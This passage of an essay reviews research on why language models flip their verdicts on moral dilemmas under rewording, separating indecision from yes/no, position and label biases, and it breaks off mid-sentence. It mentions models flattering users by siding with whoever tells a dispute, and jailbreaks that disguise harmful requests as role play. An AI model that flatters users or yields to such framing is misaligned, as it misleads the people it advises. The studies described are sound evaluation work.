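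Yuan and colleagues' dilemmas could provide a moral version of this test. In the story about the manager, honesty costs the narrator between $1,000 and $100,000, while the wording stays almost the same. Models become less likely to recommend honesty as the cost rises. If flips measure indecision, they should be most frequent at the cost where the model's recommendations are evenly split, and less frequent at lower and higher costs.

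### An early result against the tie explanation

An influential earlier study, *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024), seemed to show that uncertainty doesn't make models more sensitive to wording. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues gave nine models Pew Research Center survey questions on subjects such as politics, technology and family. They collected 50 answers to each version of a question, then compared the normalised entropy of the answers with how much the answers shifted when the question changed.

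They found no consistent relation, and contrasted this with people, who are supposed to be harder to sway when they are confident. But Krosnick and Schuman ran 27 experiments on people and found little sign of this. The detailed results do contain a pattern. The table shows the correlation between entropy and the size of the change for three kinds of rewording. A positive number means that answers moved more on questions where the model was less certain.

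| Model | Options reversed | Leading question | "Don't know" added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.50 | 0.18 | −0.25 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.66 | −0.41 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | −0.32 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | −0.32 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Solar (tuned from Llama 2 70B) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
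| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The first five models have mostly negative correlations, and the last four have only positive ones. Size alone doesn't explain the split, since the untuned Llama 2 70B is in the mostly negative group and both of its tuned versions are in the positive group.

A strong habit of choosing options by position would produce the negative correlations for reversed options, because a model with this habit has low entropy but changes its answers a lot when the options are reversed. Its low entropy reflects the habit rather than a firm opinion. Llama 2 13B, which has the most negative correlation, also has by far the largest average change when the options are reversed.

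The positive correlations could also come from chance. With 50 answers per version, a model that splits evenly between two options will seem to shift by about 8 percentage points between versions even if the wording has no effect, while a model that always gives the same answer won't shift at all. This difference alone would produce some positive correlation. The figures fit the tie explanation for the larger tuned models, but they can't confirm it without a correction for noise.

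The pattern did not hold when Tjuatja and colleagues added or removed a middle option. The correlation was then negative for all four of these models, from −0.07 to −0.39. In people, offering a middle option was the only change that consistently affected the answers of those with weaker feelings more than the answers of those with stronger feelings.

### Do different models flip on the same dilemmas?

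If a dilemma's difficulty causes the flips, different models should flip on the same dilemmas. The Reddit study offers indirect support, since some of its disputes seem to be hard for all the models. When one reasoning model rechecked or reconsidered its conclusion about a dispute, the others did so 85.2% of the time, although such rechecking appeared in only 45.8% of all the reasoning. The models reached the same verdict 24.6% of the time where they rechecked a great deal, compared with 81.7% where they rechecked little.

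Yuan and colleagues found much less overlap. They looked for dilemmas where a model recommended deception when it had to answer at once but honesty after reasoning. Of the dilemmas where at least one of two models switched this way, both switched in only about 17%. They infer that switching depends mostly on the model rather than the dilemma. But a dilemma could be close for both models and only one might switch, particularly if chance plays a part, so the low overlap is only weak evidence against closeness as the cause.

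They also found that rewording a dilemma or sampling a new answer reversed recommendations to deceive far more often than recommendations to be honest. They explain this by saying that honest answers occupy larger and more stable regions of the model's internal space, so a small disturbance is less likely to push the model out of them. Adding random noise to the models' internal activity also reversed recommendations to deceive more often than recommendations to be honest.

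The difference may partly be arithmetic. The models favoured honesty in about 80% of cases when they answered immediately. If a model had an 80% chance of recommending honesty on every run of every dilemma, a second run would on average reverse 80% of its deceptive answers and 20% of its honest ones, even though all the dilemmas were equally close.

The same arithmetic weakens one of the Reddit study's main results, that verdicts blaming no one or everyone flipped most. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva take this as a sign of genuine moral ambiguity, but these verdicts were also uncommon. The most stable verdict, blaming the other party, made up 55.6% of the original verdicts. If models redrew their verdicts at random, in proportion to these shares, that verdict would flip 44% of the time and one with a 10% share would flip 90% of the time. The real rates were much lower, so the models weren't doing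 this, but rarity alone could still produce a similar ranking.

### The kind of change matters too

Which verdicts flip most often also depends on what the researchers varied. "No one at fault" verdicts flipped nearly twice as often as verdicts against the narrator when the researchers edited the story. When they instead compared four ways of asking for the verdict, the two flipped almost equally often (82.8% and 80.0%).

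A likely reason is that one of the four protocols gave no instructions, and models that weren't asked for a verdict rarely blamed the person writing to them. This shifted judgments in the writer's favor by enough to overturn clear verdicts as well as close ones.

GPT-4.1 was the steadiest of the four models on repeated runs, with an average normalised entropy of 0.043, compared with 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. But moving the instructions to the system message flipped about twice as many of GPT-4.1's verdicts as of DeepSeek's. A model can therefore give almost the same answer on every run and still be highly sensitive to where its instructions are. Flips caused by small edits to a story can depend more on how close the moral case is, so such edits are a better way to measure indecision.

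### What factual questions can check

On factual questions, researchers can test directly whether disagreement across rewordings signals uncertainty, because they know which answers are wrong. *SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes small changes to a prompt, including paraphrases, and measures confidence by how much the answers agree. *Just Rephrase It!* (Yang, Chen and Pitas, 2024) does the same with simple rewording rules that a user can apply by hand. Both report that their confidence scores match accuracy better than scores from the methods they compared them with.

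Inconsistency across rewordings can indicate uncertainty because guesses vary more than learned answers. Suppose a model that has learned the answer to a four-option question gives it 95% of the time under any wording, and one that hasn't picks at random. Two rewordings will get different answers about 10% of the time from the first model and 75% from the second, so a disagreement is nearly eight times as likely if the model hasn't learned the answer. With only two options, as in most moral dilemmas, the guessing model's answers differ 50% of the time, and the ratio falls to about five.

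Factual tests also show where the method fails. A model that has learned a popular myth will repeat it under every wording, so consistent answers don't guarantee knowledge. A model can also give inconsistent answers about facts it knows, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did on the history test with swapped letters.

On factual questions, an answer key exposes both failures. The mother's dilemma has no answer key, so we can't tell whether a model that flips has a settled answer but is affected by the option letters, or has no settled answer. Success on factual questions therefore supports reading flips on moral questions as uncertainty only for the models and kinds of rewording that pass the factual test. Even then, it can't show that flips reflect a conflict between values in the way they reflect missing knowledge.

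## How can indecision be told apart from prompt sensitivity?

Without an answer key, researchers need another way to measure whether a model that changes its answers had a clear lean. In a study that appeared in July 2026 and was later revised, Huang used ratings to measure the lean, then checked whether the models' yes-or-no verdicts changed mostly on dilemmas where it was weak. The study also splits the influence of a question's form into separate parts.

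Huang took 20 dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues' study of yes-no bias, on subjects including assisted suicide, an overcrowded lifeboat and the killing of a tyrant, and rewrote one of them. Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, most of them at several reasoning settings, and collected about 1.35 million answers from 23 configurations. Each question was asked in a new conversation at temperature 1. Some Claude models refused to discuss two dilemmas about a vet, so the main analysis uses the other 18.

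### Measuring the lean with ratings

The rating prompts ask how morally acceptable an option is, for example on a scale from 0 to 10. A model rates each option in a separate conversation. The difference between the two ratings, divided by the length of the scale, shows which way the model leans. If it rates assisting the mother at 7 and refusing at 4, the result is 0.3. Huang repeated the comparison with two scales, three wordings ("acceptable", "right" and "should") and both directions of the scale, then averaged the 12 differences.

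The average is the graded stance, $\theta$, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive stance favours the option with the better balance of costs and benefits, and a negative one favours the option that follows a moral rule. A stance near zero means the model rates the two options about equally. On one assisted-suicide dilemma, the stance was 0.02 for GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning and 0.93 for Gemini 3 Flash, so models can differ in how close they find the same dilemma.

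Ratings depend on wording too. Across the 12 versions, the typical variation in a model's answer was between 0.10 and 0.21, depending on the configuration. In the median configuration, chance differences between repeats of the same question accounted for only about 10% of the variance. Averaging over the versions reduces this variation but can't remove a bias they all share.

### Splitting a pair of answers into stance and bias

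The yes-or-no questions come in pairs that differ by one word, such as "Do you approve of assisting?" and "Do you oppose assisting?" A supporter of assisting should answer yes to the first and no to the second. Let $p_+$ be the probability that a model's answer supports assisting when "yes" expresses that support, and $p_-$ the probability when "no" expresses it. The pair then divides into two parts:

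$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

The symmetric part, $z$, estimates the model's stance, and the antisymmetric part, $b$, measures the bias. Swapping the two probabilities leaves $z$ unchanged and reverses the sign of $b$. Both range from −1 to 1, and a negative $b$ means a bias towards "no".

| Imaginary model | $p_+$ | $p_-$ | Stance $z$ | Bias $b$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firmly supports assisting | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
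| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always says "no" | 0% | 100% | 0 | −1 |
| Leans towards assisting and towards "no" | 60% | 90% | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The coin-tosser and the model that always says "no" have the same stance, but only the second is biased. A flip rate would count both as inconsistent. Over many answers, the coin-tosser's flips cancel out in $b$ because they go in both directions equally often.

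### Position, word, label and verdict

When a prompt ends with "Answer yes or no", the word "yes" also comes first in the list, so a model that says "no" may be avoiding the first position. Huang therefore reverses the list. The pull of the word stays the same and the pull of the position changes sign:

$$b_{\text{yes first}} = \text{word} + \text{position}, \qquad b_{\text{no first}} = \text{word} - \text{position}$$

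For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, $b$ was −0.91 when "yes" came first and about −0.48, calculated from Huang's components, when "no" came first. Half the sum of these values gives a word pull of −0.70, and half their difference gives a position pull of −0.21. The model leaned strongly towards "no" and more weakly towards whichever answer came second.

The word pull still combines two possible preferences, one for the word "yes" and one for accepting whatever the question proposes. To separate them, Huang replaces the words with arbitrary labels, for instance telling the model to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no, and varies which letter means yes and which comes first. The table shows how a model with each of three habits would reply to "Do you approve of assisting?"

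| Answer code in the prompt | Always "B" | Always the first label | Always affirms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "A" for yes, "B" for no | No | Yes | Yes |
| "B" for no, "A" for yes | No | No | Yes |
| "B" for yes, "A" for no | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "A" for no, "B" for yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Shuffling letters and positions reveals the first two habits, but the model that always affirms still looks like a firm supporter of assisting. Only changing the verb reveals its habit, because the model then also affirms, under all four codes, that it opposes assisting. Huang calls this verdict attachment. It resembles the human tendency to agree with statements, which Braun looked for in models.

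### Two models with opposite problems

Comparing Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.6 Luna, both without reasoning, shows why it matters to tell indecision apart from prompt sensitivity. Negative figures mean a bias towards "no", the second answer or the letter B.

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias with "yes" listed first | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Pull of the word | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Pull of the position | −0.21 | −0.05 |
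| Verdict attachment, with letters | +0.04 | +0.42 |
| Pull of the letter | −0.40 | −0.12 |

When the answers were letters, Luna tended to affirm both that it approved of an action and that it opposed it. The result was similar with numerals (+0.38) and plus and minus signs (+0.39). An ordinary test with reversed questions would still show almost no bias in Luna, but strong bias in Sonnet 4.5.

Neutrality can explain only a small part of Sonnet 4.5's bias, most of which comes from the word "no". Someone who neither approves nor opposes can truthfully say no to both questions, and Huang accepts that forced yes-or-no answers can't fully rule out this explanation. But a neutral respondent would reject both statements whatever the labels, which should give a verdict attachment near −0.70. With letters as labels it was +0.04, though this figure covers only 11 dilemmas because the others lacked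 a complete set of readable answers. With numerals, which covered all 18, it was −0.13.

Luna's result is harder to interpret. If the pulls added up, the word "yes" would have to push Luna away from affirming by about 0.45, which would cancel the attachment in ordinary yes-or-no questions. Another of Huang's tests doesn't fit that account well. With the Chinese words for yes and no as labels, the attachment was still 0.36, but the words themselves had almost no pull. Perhaps the attachment appears mainly when the model has to translate its answer into a code.

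The same model can also look biased or unbiased depending on how the researcher reverses the question. In a further experiment, Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with separate questions about the two actions (for the mother, helping and refusing), as Cheung and colleagues had done. Luna's verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero, while its ordinary yes-no bias grew from −0.08 to −0.35.

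### Susceptibility and decisiveness

Averages over 18 dilemmas don't show whether a model changes its verdict because it has no lean or because the push is strong. Huang separates the two by fitting a curve to each configuration:

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $m$ is susceptibility, the distance by which a question form shifts the model's stance. Decisiveness, $s$, sets how sharply the verdict switches as the stance passes zero, and a smaller $s$ means a sharper switch. This is the earlier formula for lean and push, with $\theta/s$ as the lean and $m/s$ as the push, but $\theta$ now comes from the ratings, so the flips no longer have to be explained by a stance inferred from those same flips.

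| Stance $\theta$ | Susceptibility $m$ | Decisiveness $s$ | $p_+$ and $p_-$ | Split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 73% and 27% | 46 points |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 99% and 95% | 4 points |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 52% and 48% | 5 points |
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 55% and 45% | 10 points |

A large split needs both a near-tie and susceptibility. In the second row, the model is as susceptible as in the first, but its stance is so strong that both probabilities are close to 100%, which Huang calls saturation. In the third row, the dilemma is perfectly balanced, but the form barely affects the model. In the fourth row, the dilemma is balanced and the model is susceptible, but the model's verdicts follow its stance so loosely that the shift hardly shows. A small split can therefore come from a firm view, a model that the wording barely affects, or a model whose answers are mostly noise.

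Whether a stance counts as "near" depends on the size of the push. With a susceptibility of 1 and an $s$ of 0.2, a model with a stance of 0.8 would still give almost 100% in one version and 27% in the other.

Across the 23 configurations, Huang found that the two answers in a pair agreed where the ratings showed a decided stance and split near the tie, in a consistent direction for a given model. The tie explanation predicts this pattern. This is better evidence than flip rates alone, because the ratings contain no yes-or-no answers.

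But some pushes are strong enough to change the verdict even on dilemmas that aren't close. Sonnet 4.5's bias averaged −0.91 with "yes" first, and no dilemma can go below −1, so at most three of the 18 can have had a split smaller than 0.5. Its ratings gave a stance of at least 0.5, in either direction, on seven dilemmas. On at least four of those seven, its verdict depended heavily on the verb even though its ratings clearly favoured one option, so a flip from Sonnet 4.5 under these conditions is almost no evidence of indecision.

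Near-ties don't produce flips on their own either. By Huang's count, Sonnet 4.5 was near a tie on all 18 dilemmas and GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning on 17, yet the word pull was −0.70 for Sonnet and +0.01 for GPT. The count is loose, since it includes a Robin Hood dilemma on which Sonnet 4.5 had a graded stance of −0.95. A model that says "no" to nearly everything has a $z$ near zero on every dilemma, so its yes-or-no answers look balanced whatever its ratings are.

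### Three ways to get a result near zero

Three configurations with almost no average bias turned out to differ:

- **GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning** had many close dilemmas and still showed no word bias. Huang's main text calls it genuinely robust, but the supplement warns that failing to detect a bias doesn't prove there is none. The confidence interval still allows a pull towards "no" of about 22 percentage points on a perfectly balanced dilemma.
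- **Gemini 3 Flash** was near its tie on only three dilemmas, so saturation could hide a bias. The fit suggests a strong pull towards "no" and a weaker one towards the first answer, though so few close dilemmas leave both estimates very uncertain.
- **Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning** switched so sharply between verdicts ($s$ = 0.03) that the data say little about its susceptibility.

Even the first of these was robust only in one format. With letters as answers, GPT-5.4 mini had a verdict attachment of 0.22.

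### What reasoning changes

Having a model reason before it answers sometimes removes these biases, but the effect depends on the kind of bias.

| Model | Reasoning | Bias, "yes" first | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Up to 8,000 tokens | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Off | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
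| Sonnet 4.6 | Maximum | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Off | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Low | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.01 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | High | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Off | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | High | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.08 | +0.22 |

Reasoning removed most of Sonnet 4.5's bias. In Sonnet 4.6, it almost eliminated the position pull but left the word pull in place. GPT-5.4 mini was more biased at the low reasoning setting than with no reasoning. Luna's ordinary bias stayed the same, but its verdict attachment fell by about half. A test that used only reversed questions would not have detected that improvement.

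The reasoning setting doesn't reliably show how much a model reasons. At the low setting, Sonnet 5 wrote no reasoning in 99.1% of its answers and Sonnet 4.6 wrote none in 96.5%. Comparing "off" with "low" in these models therefore mostly compares answers that were all written without reasoning.

The fitted curves also change what a drop in bias means. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned, its susceptibility to the answer word fell by 59%, and its average word pull shrank from −0.40 to −0.28. But $s$ fell by slightly more, 63%. On a perfectly balanced dilemma, the split depends only on the ratio of the two:

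$$|b| = \tanh\left(\frac{|m|}{2s}\right)$$

For Haiku, this gives 50 points without reasoning and 54 with it, though the second figure is less certain because many of the answers behind it were saturated. Reasoning seems to have left fewer dilemmas close enough for the word to affect the answer, but it doesn't seem to have made the model steadier when the options are truly tied.

### Answers in the model's own words

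If answer codes cause much of the trouble, researchers can drop them. Huang also used 12 prompts that asked models to say in their own words what they would do. Two other models, one Claude and one GPT, then judged which option each answer expressed. Both found a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 answers. On the answers that both judged, they agreed 99.3% of the time, and they disagreed only about whether an answer contained a choice at all.

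Huang then scored each choice as +1 or −1 and averaged the scores for each dilemma. An average near zero means that a model's choices were divided. These averages had a median correlation of 0.87 with the graded stance and 0.87 with $z$ from the yes-or-no pairs, so three quite different methods ranked the dilemmas in much the same order.

The agreement between the judges shows only that a program can reliably read a verdict from free text. The models may not have had settled views, since at least one of the prompts began "You must decide", and an undecided respondent given that instruction will also name an option. Huang treats the high rate of commitment as evidence against neutrality, but a model could commit to assisting in one answer and to refusing in the next. The split among a model's choices is therefore more informative about indecision than the firmness of each one.

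### How far the results reach

The analysis uses only 18 dilemmas, all familiar enough that they may have appeared in the models' training data. The curve assumes that a question form pushes equally hard in both directions and that a model is tied between the two verdicts at a graded stance of exactly zero. If the second assumption is wrong and a model's verdict switches at a stance of 0.2, the dilemmas that look balanced in its ratings are not the ones on which it is undecided. A high correlation doesn't rule out this error, because adding 0.2 to every stance leaves the correlation unchanged.

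Huang tested the fitted curve on ten new dilemmas with Haiku 4.5, without reasoning. The predictions came first and the yes-or-no answers afterwards.

| Pull | Predicted | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| Position | −0.37 | −0.32 |

The method predicted the average effects closely, but it was less accurate for single dilemmas. Predicted and observed effects correlated at only 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for the position, and reusing the old average would have predicted the position effects more accurately. All ten dilemmas were near the tie, which left little variation to predict. Still, the method has so far been better at describing a model's general habits than at determining whether the model is undecided about a particular case.

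The graded stance is also an answer to a prompt. It avoids the words "yes" and "no", but a model could still favor certain numbers, such as those in the middle of a scale. A stance near zero means only that the model rated the options about equally, which could be due to uncertainty, indifference or incomparability.

### A procedure for new dilemmas

Most of a general method comes from Huang's design, and the rest comes from the earlier studies of wording, translation and difficulty. The method starts with changes to the prompt that leave the dilemma intact. Van Nuenen distinguishes these from added appeals that could reasonably alter a verdict.

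The first thing to measure is the noise floor, or how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. When Huang repeated identical prompts days or weeks later, Sonnet 4.5 changed 1.2% of its answers, Haiku 4.5 changed 2.5% and Luna changed 14.4%. A flip rate of 15% across rewordings would therefore be a large effect in Sonnet 4.5 but ordinary variation in Luna. Small samples add more noise. With ten answers to each of two versions of a near-tie dilemma, the difference in how often the model picks a given option has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes 200 answers per version.

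A model's answers can also drift over time. Between June and August 2026, one measure of order bias in Sonnet 4.6 shrank from −0.18 to −0.09, although the model's name and documented version hadn't changed. A researcher who asked all the "approve" questions in June and all the "oppose" questions in August could mistake such drift for an effect of wording. Mixing the two sets of questions throughout data collection avoids this problem.

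Next, researchers should apply the same changes of form to clear moral cases, such as the teacher who can either report a cheating student or assault him. Flips are a useful sign of difficulty only if they are much rarer on these cases than on hard dilemmas. A low flip rate on clear cases shows that changes of form can't overturn a strong preference, though the model may still be sensitive to them, since saturation could hide their effect.

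Factual questions about the story add two checks. "Is the mother terminally ill?" and "Is the mother in good health?" have opposite correct answers, so a model that says "no" to both has a problem unrelated to morality. A question the story leaves open, such as whether the mother has a sister, shows how the model responds when it has no grounds for either answer. If it responds to hard dilemmas as it does to the open questions, and to clear dilemmas as it does to the answerable ones, indecision becomes a more plausible explanation. All of Huang's questions concern the 20 dilemmas themselves, so the study's data don't allow this comparison.

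The researcher can then vary the verb, the order, the label and the meaning of the label in every combination, and check the direction of each shift. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, small models' support for the proposed action rose from 24% to as much as 100% when the wording contained a negation. A shift in the same direction on every kind of dilemma suggests a habit of answering. But it doesn't rule out indecision, because an undecided model with a slight preference for "no" will also shift the same way each time. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to check whether the shift disappears when the model clearly favors one answer.

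Finally, the researcher needs to measure the model's stance in a different way, such as through ratings or free text, and ideally in a format that permits doubt, like the "Ambiguous" option in *CLASH*. It also helps to change the stance deliberately. For example, a model's stance might rise from 0 to 0.8 if the mother has left written instructions that strengthen the case for assisting. With the values in the first row of the earlier table, the split should then shrink from 46 points to 4. If it stayed large, that would suggest that the question's form overrides its content.

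| Test | Result that supports indecision | Result that supports prompt sensitivity alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical prompt, repeated | Verdicts vary | Verdicts hardly vary |
| Clear moral cases | Few flips | Many flips |
| Factual questions about the story | Correct in every form | Errors that follow the form |
| Independent stance | Near zero where verdicts flip | Clearly on one side where verdicts flip |
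| Stronger case for one option | The split shrinks | The split stays |
| "Ambiguous" allowed | The model often chooses it | The model keeps taking sides |

No single row is decisive. A model that breaks every tie by position will repeat the same verdict no matter how undecided it is, and safety training may lead a model to choose "Ambiguous" even when it leans toward one answer. The case for indecision is strong when most of the rows agree, particularly if those include the rows on independent stance and clear cases.

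Huang's figures suggest that a flip is better evidence of indecision in some models than in others. According to the fitted curve for Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning, one answer to each version of a question will conflict 54% of the time when the stance is zero and 4% of the time when it is 0.8, so a flip is about 13 times as likely on a tied dilemma as on a decided one. At a moderate stance of 0.4, the answers still conflict 23% of the time, so a flip is much weaker evidence of a tie rather than a mild lean. Sonnet 4.5 reversed itself even on dilemmas where its ratings were lopsided, so a flip from that model would hardly help distinguish a tie from a strong lean.

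## Does a consistent answer show a settled moral view?

Matching answers are weaker evidence of a settled view than conflicting answers are of an unsettled one. On Huang's fitted curve for Sonnet 4.6, a flip is about 13 times as likely on a tied dilemma as on a decided one, but a match is only about twice as likely on a decided dilemma (96%) as on a tied one (46%).

A model that chose at random between refusing and assisting would give the same verdict ten times in a row only once in 512 attempts, on average. A long run of identical verdicts therefore makes random choice very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a habit that has little to do with the mother's case.

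### Consistency without a settled view

Safety training could teach a model the rule "when in doubt, never help anyone die". The model would then give the child the same advice however the question was posed, even if it would have favored neither answer without that training. Similar training at different companies could also explain Shi and Scherrer's finding that a few large proprietary models shared clear preferences in ambiguous scenarios.

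One way to detect such a default is to change a detail that should affect the answer. A *Nature* paper by Haas, the philosopher Joshua May and colleagues, described by the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site (UAB Reporter, 2026), distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A competent model gives appropriate answers because of the morally relevant considerations. It should treat a lie to one's spouse differently if the lie protects a surprise party, but not if it is told on a Tuesday instead of a Monday.

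A model that advises refusing regardless of the mother's prognosis and wishes may be following a default. But someone who sincerely believes that killing is always wrong would also give the same advice every time, so the unchanging answer doesn't show whether the model holds a moral view. Testing the same principle in a case that looks different, such as a soldier whose dying comrade begs to be shot, would help distinguish the two.

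A model may also answer a famous dilemma consistently because the standard answer was in its training data. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* reviewed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 66 relied on fixed sets of test cases, which newer models may have been trained on.

In the trolley problem, the most famous moral dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large man into its path. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, put each dilemma 1,000 times to two OpenAI models from 2024, both since superseded. GPT-4o answered directly, while o1-mini reasoned before answering.

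| Dilemma | Model | Yes | No | Other reply | Refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pull the lever? | GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Pull the lever? | o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Push the man? | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Push the man? | o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

Pfeffer and colleagues suggest that o1-mini used some of its extra processing to produce more stable answers. Recall could also explain the stability. The prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem" and didn't describe the case, so the model had to draw on what it had read about it.

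The footbridge answers are also evidence against o1-mini having a settled principle. It should have said yes to pushing the man if it always favoured saving the most lives, or no if it drew the usual line between diverting a threat and using a person as a means. Instead its answers varied, and a third were refusals that probably came from restrictions on violent content. Its verdict on the lever may still have been settled, as it is for many people who can't explain why the footbridge seems different.

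Pfeffer and colleagues used a single prompt for each dilemma, so the 99.2% shows only that repeating the prompt didn't change the answer. Conversely, a score that compares question forms can miss variation between runs. Two runs of GPT-4o on the lever case would give opposite verdicts about 25% of the time (2 × 0.415 × 0.307), but QF-C would still be a perfect 1 if the proportions of each answer stayed the same under every question form.

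### A model that learned to argue

Training can also make a model more consistent without rewarding consistency. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet tested whether a model that learns to argue better also judges better. They trained Gemma 4 4B, the small model that changed its answers on MoralChoice more often when the scenarios were more ambiguous.

A larger model extracted dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. A logic program kept the 156 in which a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. The small model argued each dilemma from five assigned viewpoints, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, writing eight answers each time. It then judged every pair of its answers in both orders, and training reinforced the answers that won. The reward did not depend on whether the model gave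 the same verdict when a dilemma's options were swapped.

The researchers also tested the untrained model with four worked examples in its prompt, either picked at random or chosen to target the problem at hand. The first three rows of the table come from MoralChoice and the rest from ELEPHANT, a test built from 1,391 posts asking for advice.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Targeted examples | Random examples |
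| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order flips, ambiguous scenarios | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Ambiguity recognised | 16.0% | 19.1% | 22.1% | 30.3% |
| Clear-cut scenarios called irresolvable | 5 of 587 | 3 | 32 | 103 |
| Sides with the narrator in both tellings | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% | 48.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% | 81.4% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

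Training cut how often the model changed its answer when the options were reordered by more than half. But when the model heard the same dispute from each side in turn, it still sided with whoever was speaking in 44% of cases. A measure based only on option order would therefore make the model look much more consistent, even though it could still side with both people in the same dispute.

The trained model also accepted the user's description of a problem slightly more often. Its accuracy on MORABLES, a test that asks for the moral of a fable, fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. This is modest evidence about moral judgment, because finding the lesson of a fable is closer to reading comprehension than to deciding what someone should do. But it counts against the idea that the model had become better at moral questions in general.

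The style changed most. The model's answers used "must" and "should" much more often, and "because" and "although" less often. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts may rely on the user's premise because it is the most readily available.

Part of the fall in flips could come from answers becoming less random. Even if option order had no effect, raising the probability of the favoured verdict on every dilemma from about 92% to 97% would cut flips by more than half. For a model that answers without reasoning, lowering the sampling temperature from 0.7 to about 0.5 would have much the same effect, but it wouldn't give the model moral convictions.

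The worked examples make it even harder to read consistency as conviction. Four targeted examples from clear-cut scenarios brought flips on the ambiguous ones down to 2.1% without any guidance on whether to help a dying parent. It is more plausible that they changed how the model answered than that they settled its views on hundreds of hard cases. (The 26.8% for siding with the narrator comes from a different set of examples, chosen to discourage flattery, so no single prompt achieved both results.)

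### How far the experiment reaches

The researchers trained one small model and ran each version of the training only once. Two variants gave similar flip rates, though. One used computer-generated dilemmas instead of novels, and the other also trained the model's private reasoning. Both sided with the narrator more often than the main version did, so the gap between consistency and judgment didn't depend on using novels or on leaving the private reasoning untrained.

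Some of the measures are also uncertain. The evaluated model scored its own answers for whether the advice was indirect and whether they accepted the user's framing. In a larger model's scores of the same answers, acceptance of the framing rose from 54.3% before training to 58.6% after. Both models' scores show a rise, but their rates before training differ by a factor of ten. The results for flips, siding with the narrator and fables don't require a judge, and most of the argument depends on them.

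As with the random examples, some of the trained model's uncertainty may now appear as recognised ambiguity instead of flips. But recognised ambiguity rose by 3.1 percentage points and flips fell by 7.7, so this shift probably explains less than half of the fall in flips.

The gain in consistency was also limited to verdicts. When the model compared two arguments written by people, reversing their order changed its preference in 29.9% of pairs before training and 38.5% after. If training had made the model less sensitive to option order in general, both kinds of flip should have become less common.

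### Training for consistency itself

Other researchers train models directly to be consistent. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) record a model's answer to a clean prompt, such as a factual question. They then add a misleading cue, such as a remark that the user likes a wrong answer, and train the model to reply as it did without the cue. Another version trains the model to keep its internal activity, the numbers it computes while reading, close to what the clean prompt produced.

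Consistency training made Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller models more resistant to users' wrong suggestions without lowering their scores on a general knowledge test. An early test shows why this training might work. When researchers replaced a small model's internal activity on a prompt containing a wrong suggestion with its activity on the same prompt without the suggestion, the model avoided following the suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%.

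These are good results for questions where the clean answer is usually right. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the training teaches no new good behaviour and only makes existing behaviour more robust. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) extends the approach by training a model to refuse a harmful request disguised by role play or a hypothetical story, just as it refuses the direct request. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) applies the idea to more parts of a model's internal activity. It treats failures of this kind as a sign that superficial features of the prompt, rather than a stable lack of ability or preference, cause at least some bad behaviour.

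A dilemma without a clear answer is different. Suppose a model refuses to assist the mother 55% of the time under the clean prompt. The training tries to minimise

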